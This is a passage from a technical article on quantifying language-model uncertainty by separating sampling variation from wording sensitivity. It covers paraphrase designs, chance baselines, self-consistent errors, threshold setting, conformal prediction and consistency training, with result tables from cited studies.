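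If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the *Seinfeld* model's answers under each wording is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The averages for the two wordings are 0.95 and 0.05, and their variance is 0.2025. The total variance is 0.25, and wording accounts for 81% of it. Wording's share was 71% with entropy, so shares from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

For free text, Cox and colleagues turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists, and add up the variance of each number across the answers. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure can treat two answers as partly alike.

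They asked GPT-3.5 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at temperature 1. They repeated each experiment five times. The table shows how well total variance and semantic entropy predicted errors, measured by AUROC. (The researchers call this calibration, but it measures ranking.)

| Paraphrases × samples of each | TriviaQA: variance | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | Natural Questions: variance | Natural Questions: semantic entropy |
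|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.756 | 0.668 | 0.602 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.615 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.621 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.803 | 0.696 | 0.620 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.611 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.812 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.821 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.624 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.820 | 0.720 | 0.633 |

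Spreading six samples over six paraphrases instead of one wording raised the AUROC for variance on TriviaQA from 0.790 to 0.849, slightly better than taking 12 samples of one wording. The gain was smaller on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing also raised the AUROC for semantic entropy, so the benefit does not come only from the new measure. Results for the same split varied by about 0.01 between runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

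Paraphrasing helps because samples of one wording all share that wording's effect, so taking more of them can't average it out. Suppose half of all wordings make the *Seinfeld* model say "yes" 95% of the time and the other half make it say "no" 95% of the time. The typical error in estimating the pooled share of "yes" is 46 percentage points with six samples of one randomly chosen wording, and 20 points with one sample of each of six wordings.

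With one sample per wording, the tester can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance under each wording is automatically zero, so all of the variation appears to come from the wording. With 12 samples in total, four paraphrases with three samples each predicted TriviaQA errors at least as well as any other split. This split also lets the tester estimate both kinds of uncertainty, though three samples per wording are still too few to diagnose any single question reliably.

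When the samples were spread over several paraphrases, the variance within wordings and the variance between wordings each predicted errors almost as well as the total. In the four-by-three split on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.869 for the average variance within each wording, 0.870 for the variance between wordings and 0.874 for the total. For GPT-3.5, the questions that ranked as risky on one part therefore mostly ranked as risky on the other. Separating the two parts may add little to error prediction, but it is necessary for explaining where the uncertainty comes from.

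Raising the temperature also spreads out a model's answers and is easier than writing paraphrases. In Cox and colleagues' tests, it improved the ranking of errors too but made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing gave the largest improvement of the methods they tried without lowering accuracy. The other methods included adding irrelevant tokens to the question and changing the general instructions to the model.

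*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also reports a benefit from paraphrases. Its method returns a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, going from two paraphrases to four and then six made the sets smaller and more likely to contain the right answer. Adding paraphrases also increased the total budget, so the result doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget.

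### How much of the variance ratio is chance?

Cox and colleagues used the share of variance between wordings to compare the base Llama 2 7B model with the chat version, which Meta trained further on human feedback. Their baseline for a model unaffected by wording is 1/n_s, where n_s is the number of samples per paraphrase.

That baseline is too high. Write n_p for the number of paraphrases and σ² for the variance of a single answer, and suppose wording has no effect. The average of n_s answers then has a variance of σ²/n_s. For the two parts to add up to the total, each variance must divide by the number of items, which makes it slightly too small on average. Allowing for this gives

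expected variance between wordings = σ²(n_p − 1)/(n_p n_s)

expected total variance = σ²(n_p n_s − 1)/(n_p n_s)

The baseline is the first expression divided by the second:

(n_p − 1)/(n_p n_s − 1)

Shuffling a question's answers among its wordings gives the same ratio on average, unless the answers are all identical. The formula approaches 1/n_s as the number of paraphrases grows. For two paraphrases with six samples each, it gives 1/11, or 9.1%, while 1/n_s is 16.7%.

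The table shows the TriviaQA results for 12 samples.

| Paraphrases × samples of each | AUROC: base / chat | Share between wordings: base / chat | 1/n_s | Exact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 / 0.792 | – | – | – |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 / 0.818 | 34.0% / 38.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 0.881 / 0.828 | 38.0% / 40.7% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| 4 × 3 | 0.881 / 0.825 | 44.2% / 46.3% | 33.3% | 27.3% |
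| 6 × 2 | 0.881 / 0.836 | 52.8% / 53.5% | 50.0% | 45.5% |

The exact baseline makes both models look more sensitive to wording than Cox and colleagues suggest. But the constants in their formula give a share of 50% to each question on which all 12 answers match, which complicates the comparison. Unless there are six paraphrases, 50% is well above the baseline, so a model can get a higher average simply by giving identical answers more often.

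This could account for most of the difference between the two models. In a simplified case with no wording effect, where the chat model's answers all match on an extra 10% of questions, its average share would be higher than the base model's by 4.1, 3.2, 2.3 and 0.5 points in the four designs. The real differences are 4.0, 2.7, 2.1 and 0.7. The differences on Natural Questions also shrink across the designs, from 6.6 points to 1.2. If the chat model were more sensitive to wording, the gap should be more even across designs.

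Some of the sensitivity must still be real, because with six paraphrases both models have shares above 50%, which is more than chance and matching answers combined could produce. But the shares are weak evidence that training on human feedback made the model more sensitive.

Spreading 12 samples over six paraphrases raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. On Natural Questions, the chat model's rose from 0.681 to 0.731 and the base model's hardly changed. Repeated answers to one wording therefore predicted the chat model's errors less well than the base model's, and paraphrasing narrowed the gap. The base model's errors were still easier to predict, however the samples were split among paraphrases.

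### Answers that are stable, certain and wrong

If a model gives the same answer with certainty under every wording, within-wording uncertainty and between-wording disagreement are both zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. More samples or paraphrases therefore cannot distinguish a stable wrong answer from a stable right one.

Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a question about which drug to give a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the researchers reordered the options. The instruction-tuned version repeatedly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

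Their figures allow a rough estimate of how common such answers are. On Med-HALT, the medical benchmark this question comes from, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 34.6% accuracy and changed its choice on 31.0% of questions, so it kept the same choice on 69.0%. At most 34.6% of all questions could have had a stable right answer, so at least 34.4% had a stable wrong one. The chat version of Llama 2 13B had almost the same accuracy but changed its choice on 60.5% of questions, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 4.6%. These answers were stable across option orders but not necessarily certain, because the researchers recorded only the model's top choice.

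A model can have a low sensitivity score because it consistently fails the same problems. On programming problems, Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 79.8% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B was right 70.8% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.07. Llama tended to fail the hard problems under every template, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some.

#### Errors that survive resampling

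*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question in the same words. An error counted as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same wrong meaning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

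Some of the errors in this category came from models that were less than certain, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes a model's answers more consistent than at 1. If a model gives a one-word answer 80% of the time at temperature 1, it gives that answer 94% of the time at 0.5, and all 15 samples will match in 40% of tests.

The next table shows how well different scores separated each kind of error from correct answers, given as the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

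| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on self-consistent errors largely because of how those errors are defined. The researchers select them because all the samples match, so their entropy is close to zero, and a right answer can't have much less. The other rows are better evidence, because those scores played no part in the selection. They show that self-consistent errors also tend to have high token probabilities, and that the model often judges them to be true.

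*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether repeated samples match and whether their tokens have high probability. Chauhan calls errors with both properties "entrenched", and neither consistency scores nor token-probability scores should detect them. On TriviaQA, the best score of each kind had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan reads this as a shift towards entrenched errors in stronger models, which fits Tan and colleagues' result. Faulty reference answers could contribute to both findings, because a stronger model will be marked wrong on those questions every time.

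#### What paraphrasing adds

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Chauhan reworded the questions, so some of the errors they call self-consistent or entrenched may depend on the wording. *HACK* (2025) looks for such errors. The researchers find questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then look for equivalent prompts that it answers wrongly with high certainty. Resampling one of those prompts would not reveal the error, but comparing it with the direct question would. Faghih and colleagues found frequent answer changes, which suggests that paraphrasing can expose many errors, but their finding does not show how many of those errors a model makes with certainty.

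Detecting errors that persist through both resampling and paraphrasing requires evidence from outside the model. Another model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier trained on a second model's internal states, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

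Ganesh and colleagues found that giving models relevant Wikipedia text increased the number of stable correct answers. It also turned many stable errors into unstable ones, because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. Those answers were still unreliable, but a tester could detect them by rewording the question.

A second model is much less useful when it lacks the same knowledge as the first. Chauhan tested three models on 500 questions that have no known answer, and the models often invented one and repeated it with confidence. The best scores from repeated samples, token probabilities and other models acting as judges had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59, close to guessing. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions beforehand and having the system decline to answer them.

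## Combining the measures and deciding what may be claimed

For each question, a tester should calculate within-wording uncertainty and between-wording disagreement separately and look at the answers to each wording before averaging over questions. Averaging earlier mixes questions that need different remedies.

### Two questions with the same total

Suppose a tester asks a model two questions, each in six equivalent wordings, and samples ten answers to each wording. Every answer has one of two meanings, labeled A and B. The table shows how many of the ten answers to each wording had meaning A.

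| | Wording 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 39 of 60 |
| Second question | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 39 of 60 |

The model answers A 65% of the time on both questions, so both have a pooled entropy of 0.93 bits. For the first question, three wordings have an entropy of 0 and three have 0.47 bits. The average is 0.23 bits, which leaves 0.70 bits of disagreement between wordings. For the second, each wording has an entropy of either 0.88 or 0.97 bits. The average is 0.93 bits, which leaves only 0.01 bits of disagreement.

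Shuffling either question's answers among its wordings produces an average of 0.07 bits of false disagreement. Fewer than one shuffle in a billion would match the first question's 0.70 bits. For the second question, every shuffle produces at least as much disagreement as the real data, because 39 answers can't be divided among six wordings more evenly than they already are.

The first set of counts supports the claim that the answer depends on the wording. Wordings 4 and 5 got B in 19 of 20 answers, and the other four got A in 38 of 40. The counts don't support the claim that the model is 65% sure of A, because no wording got A close to 65% of the time.

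The second set supports the claim that the model leans towards A by about two to one under all six wordings, but it doesn't rule out an effect of wording. If the true shares were 75% for half the wordings and 55% for the rest, disagreement would be only 0.03 bits, less than chance usually adds.

Repetition also affects the two questions differently. Taking the majority of 11 answers to one wording would raise the chance of getting A on the second question from 65% to about 85%. On the first question, the same procedure would make B almost certain for anyone using wording 4 or 5.

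### The procedure

1. For each question, make a table of counts with a row for each wording and a column for each meaning. Give refusals their own column.
2. Calculate both parts in bits, and shuffle the answers to see how much disagreement chance would produce.
3. Read the wordings whose answers differ from the rest, and check again that they are equivalent.
4. Calculate intervals by resampling whole wordings.
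5. Measure the effect of option order separately.
6. Average over questions, and check accuracy on a labelled sample.

The second step has to account for refusals. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks its sampling variation as undefined, because a zero would make refusal look like perfect stability. The study measures sampling variation over ten random seeds and wording variation at temperature 0. These figures come from different settings, so they can't be added to give a total.

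In the third step, the readers shouldn't know which answers each wording received, because dropping a wording for its answers would remove the evidence that the model is sensitive to wording. If the readers decide that wordings 4 and 5 of the first question ask for something different, the tester can drop them, and disagreement falls from 0.70 bits to 0.05, about what chance would produce. If they find the wordings equivalent, the tester has to keep both.

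Wordings 4 and 5 may share a feature, such as a verb that the others lack. To find out whether that feature causes the change, the tester should write new wordings with and without it and collect new answers.

### Treating wordings as the sampling unit

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) explains that when a study varies the prompt, the experimental unit is the prompt condition. Treating the 60 answers to a question as independent evidence about how the model handles rewording would therefore be pseudoreplication, which makes results look more certain than they are.

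Generalising from a test of one wording to all wordings is a mistake that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake of using many prompts but sampling each only once.

To resample by wording, the tester draws six wordings at random with replacement, keeps all ten answers to each, and calculates the share of answers that are A. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The table compares this method with two others.

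| How the 95% interval is calculated | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all 60 answers as independent | 53–77% | 53–77% |
| Resampling whole wordings | 32–97% | 62–68% |
| From the spread of the six percentages (t-interval) | 16–100% | 59–71% |

The first row gives both questions the same interval, although a new wording of the first question could get almost any result. Resampling shows this variation, but with only six wordings its interval is still too narrow. Lin recommends resampling as a check, not as the standard remedy when there are few clusters. The t-interval is more cautious, and for the first question it would extend past 100% if it were not capped, which is a sign that six wordings are too few. For the second question, the wording-based intervals are narrow because the counts happen to be unusually even, so the tester should report the wider 53–77%.

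Resampling also shows how far to trust a majority vote. B would win in about 18% of the resampled sets for the first question, and another 7% would be tied. B would never win for the second question.

With many questions, the right method depends on whether they share wordings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score. For one model at one temperature, it simplifies to

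variance = σ²_question / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_interaction / (NV) + σ²_repeat / (NVR)

Here N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. The second term covers templates that raise or lower scores on every question, and the third covers wording effects specific to one question. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding questions never reduces it.

Suppose scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 40 points, templates shift the average with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test uses one template. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4 points if the tester ignores the variation between templates and 5 points if the tester includes it. With 10,000 questions, the two standard errors are 0.4 and 3 points. When questions share templates, the tester therefore has to resample templates as well as questions. When each question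 has its own paraphrases, the tester can resample only the questions, keeping each question's paraphrases with it.

Changing the prompt template can have little effect on an average score. Messing found that all the terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. These figures fit the earlier finding that gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel.

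Repeated calls also did little to make the MMLU average more precise. Asking everything three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design selected using Messing's method. But a tester who wants to know why answers vary still needs repeated calls.

### Measuring option order separately

If every wording appears with every option order, the disagreement across all the prompts divides again:

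total disagreement = disagreement between wordings, with orders pooled + disagreement between orders, averaged over wordings

For a model that always picks the first of two options, the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. Without this split, the whole bit would look like an effect of the prompt in general.

The split can mislead when wording and order interact. Suppose a model always picks the first option under one wording and the last under another. When the orders are pooled, the answers divide evenly under each wording, so wording seems to have no effect. But when the order is fixed, changing the wording reverses the answer. Pooling the wordings first would instead assign the whole bit to wording. If the two calculations disagree, the tester should report the full table of results by wording and order.

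### Averaging last

The two example questions have an average within-wording uncertainty of 0.58 bits and an average disagreement of 0.35 bits, but this pair of averages describes neither question. Reporting how many questions show each pattern, followed by the averages, is more informative than reporting the averages alone.

Averages of signed changes are worse, because positive and negative changes can cancel. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared requests for the probability of a claim with requests for the probability of its opposite. With evidence in the prompt, one Qwen model's answers were exactly consistent for 215 of 288 pairs, but the errors in the rest partly offset one another in the signed average. Averaging the absolute sizes of the changes avoids this.

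A report should give both parts in bits, the wordings and their weights, the answers to each wording, the temperature, the number of samples and the refusal rate. It should also state whether the unit for the intervals is the answer, the wording or the question.

### Why one combined score loses the diagnosis

Pooled entropy is already a combined score, and it gives the two example questions the same value. Averaging several measures has the same drawback. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to answer by calculating

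support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three repeated answers that agree with the majority, P is how similar the answer stays after a rewording, and C is the share of the answer's content words found in the supplied text. The system declines to answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55.

C is zero when no text is supplied. A model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, but mostly changes its answer when the question is reworded (A = 1, P = 1/3), then has a deficit of 0.56. A model that is slightly inconsistent on both measures (A = 2/3, P = 2/3) has the same deficit. The system declines in both cases, but asking again could help only the second model.

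A high value on one measure can also hide a complete failure on another. Suppose a model's repeated answers all agree and every content word of its answer appears in the supplied text, but rewording changes the answer entirely. Its deficit is 0.33, so the system still answers.

### What each pattern permits

In the table, "low" and "high" mean below and above a threshold that the tester has set for the task.

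| Within wordings | Between wordings | Claim the data support | Claim to avoid | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model gives this answer reliably under the wordings tested | The answer is correct | Accept it, subject to an accuracy check |
| Low | High | The answer depends on the wording | The model is undecided, or its confidence equals the pooled share | Revise any wordings that aren't equivalent; if all are, report the range across wordings |
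| High | Low | The model doesn't settle on an answer, though it may lean towards one | The question has no answer | Ask for clarification if the question has two readings; otherwise abstain or report the lean |
| High | High | The answer varies both with the wording and between repeats | One of the two causes explains everything | Abstain, then collect more samples and wordings |
| Undefined | Undefined | The model usually refuses | The model is consistent | Report the refusal rate |

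A yes/no question can reach the fourth row only if both thresholds fit under the 1-bit ceiling. A large effect of option order needs a separate entry because it shows that the choice depends on position or label. In that case, the tester should report both orders or ask for the answer in free text.

For the first example question, answer A ranges from 0% to 100% across wordings. That range doesn't help someone who wants an answer, but it is accurate.

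The counts don't show whether a question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know how to answer it, so deciding whether to ask for clarification or abstain requires reading the question and the answers. A model can do some of this itself. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives models a written summary of their own sampled answers and lets them choose among those three responses. The six models tested rarely asked for clarification or abstained by default, but with the summary, their choices matched their uncertainty better and their answers improved.

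### Setting thresholds on the task

A consistency threshold doesn't transfer easily from one model to another, because the same level of consistency can go with very different error rates. Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 across larger models but were negatively correlated across smaller ones.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested a fixed consistency threshold on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four financial question sets and altered each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each kind. Accepting only answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1 reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of all the wrong answers were still accepted.

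| Question set | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with consistency of at least 0.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered Financial Analyst, level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| Chartered Financial Analyst, level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| Chartered Market Technician | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA (free-form calculations) | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The same threshold let through about half of the errors in one set and five-sixths in another. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced accepted errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all cases. The figures cover paraphrasing together with other changes, including translation, distracting text and negation, and each question counted once for every kind of change.

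To set a threshold, a tester takes questions with known answers from the task itself and runs them with the wordings and temperature the system will use. For each possible threshold, the tester calculates the error rate among accepted answers and the share of questions left unanswered, then chooses a threshold and checks it on fresh questions. The check needs a reasonable number of questions, because even if 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

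Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the error rate among accepted answers and the share of all errors that the threshold lets through. Agreement with a second model can't replace a labelled sample, because both models can be wrong on the same cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong in 282 of 4,264 shared cases, compared with the 45 expected if their errors were independent.

A threshold also needs testing on data that wasn't used to set it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares a model trained to abstain with a separate filter on a fixed model's answers, using two different question sets and confidence thresholds absent from training. These tests are sensible for any rule about when to answer, including one based on disagreement between wordings.

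### Pooling answers and self-paraphrasing

A system can make its answers more consistent by rewording each question internally and giving the most common answer. Whether this also makes them more accurate depends on how often the model was already right, because voting strengthens whichever result, right or wrong, is more common. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, majority voting across paraphrases beat the average paraphrase for all 13 models on GSM8K, where most answers were right. On SimpleQA, where most were wrong, voting did worse than the average paraphrase for 11 of the 13.

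Across all four datasets, the vote was more accurate than the benchmark's original wording in only 8 of 52 comparisons. This may understate the accuracy of voting on the factual questions, because the researchers took the majority of grades there rather than of answers, so three different wrong answers would outvote two identical right ones.

Faghih and colleagues also tested self-paraphrasing on part of SimpleQA. In this method, the model rewords the question several times and then answers with those versions in its context. The last column gives the share of attempted answers that were correct.

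| Model | Correct: before / after | Incorrect: before / after | Correct among attempted: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% / 12.3% | 39.5% / 68.2% | 19% / 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% / 41.8% | 50.0% / 50.2% | 44% / 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% / 18.4% | 25.5% / 18.9% | 45% / 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% / 5.8% | 39.2% / 54.0% | 9% / 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% / 2.0% | 3.7% / 10.8% | 21% / 16% |
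| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% / 1.1% | 2.4% / 21.8% | 17% / 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% / 4.0% | 48.3% / 76.3% | 5% / 5% |

The researchers report an improvement for six of the seven models because the share of correct answers rose. But most of these models mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 percentage points and its incorrect answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of its net additional answers was right. The result for GPT-4.1 supports the method most strongly, because correct answers rose by 2.4 points and errors barely increased. GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers and fewer incorrect ones.

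### Paraphrase-aware conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one. It uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off that would have kept the right answer in the set for a chosen share of them, such as 90%. It then applies that cut-off to new questions. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the chance that the set contains the right answer to a particular question may be lower than 90%.

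The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the scores of the old and new questions would not change their joint distribution. Rewording only the new questions can break this. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, one method averaged Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities over paraphrases. Its sets contained the right answer for 90.4% of MMLU questions in their original wording, but for 84.8% when the new questions were reworded and the cut-off stayed the same.

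The paper's method rewords each question several times, runs a small classifier on the model's internal state for each version, and averages the resulting scores. The guarantee holds if the same rewriting program has processed both the old and new questions. If it has processed only the new ones, the guarantee also requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase produce the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. A program that makes a text more formal each time would fail this condition. Real users' wordings might also fail it, because they differ from a program's.

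When only the new questions were reworded, the method's answer sets contained the right answer for 92% to 96% of questions on five benchmarks, with one cut-off for each benchmark. A separate comparison, averaged over the same benchmarks, isolates the effect of pooling six wordings.

| Scores based on | Wordings | Accuracy | Sets containing the right answer | Options that enter or leave the set after rewording |
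|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 1 | 80.4% | 90.0% | 0.20 |
| Trained classifier | 6 | 80.3% | 89.8% | 0.17 |
| Raw probabilities | 1 | 65.7% | 91.4% | 0.36 |
| Raw probabilities | 6 | 65.5% | 86.1% | 0.58 |

Pooling made the sets more stable with the classifier but less stable with raw probabilities. It did not make the classifier's answers more accurate. The gain in accuracy came from the classifier itself, which had learned from correct answers, so the method needs labelled data. In its main form, it also needs access to the model's internal states.

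### Training for consistency

Training can reduce disagreement by penalising a model when its output distributions for two paraphrases differ. But the model can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that MedGemma-4B, when trained on consistency alone, answered "yes" to everything and its accuracy fell to chance.

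They then added a second penalty for wrong answers. Rewording now changed the answers to 7 of 158 chest X-ray questions, down from 23. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. The model became much more consistent without becoming measurably more accurate. On X-rays from another collection, the share of answers changed by rewording fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

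Another approach uses the model's own majority answer as the training target, so it needs no labels. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on 11 datasets. Agreement between prompt templates rose by 11.6 points on average. The average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 8.9 points.

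The gains depended on the quality of the majority answers. On one dataset that tests whether a sentence follows from a text, agreement rose from 52% to 79% and F1 from 39 to 58. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. A Llama model trained the same way also became more consistent on that test, and its F1 fell from 35 to 30. Hejabi and colleagues note that the Qwen model's majority answers were least reliable on the datasets where its F1 didn't improve.

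Consistency training can improve accuracy even without a penalty for wrong answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports such a gain on TriviaQA for a system that looks up documents before answering. The paper attributes the gain to correct answers being easier to reproduce across paraphrases than invented ones. The MedGemma shortcut may also work less well on open-ended questions, since no single reply suits them all.

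The paper concedes that the training can produce consistent wrong answers, but argues that these are better than inconsistent ones because they are more predictable. They are worse for error detection, however, because disagreement between wordings is a warning sign and the training removes it. A threshold set before such training may therefore let more errors through afterwards, so the tester has to set it again with a new labelled sample.
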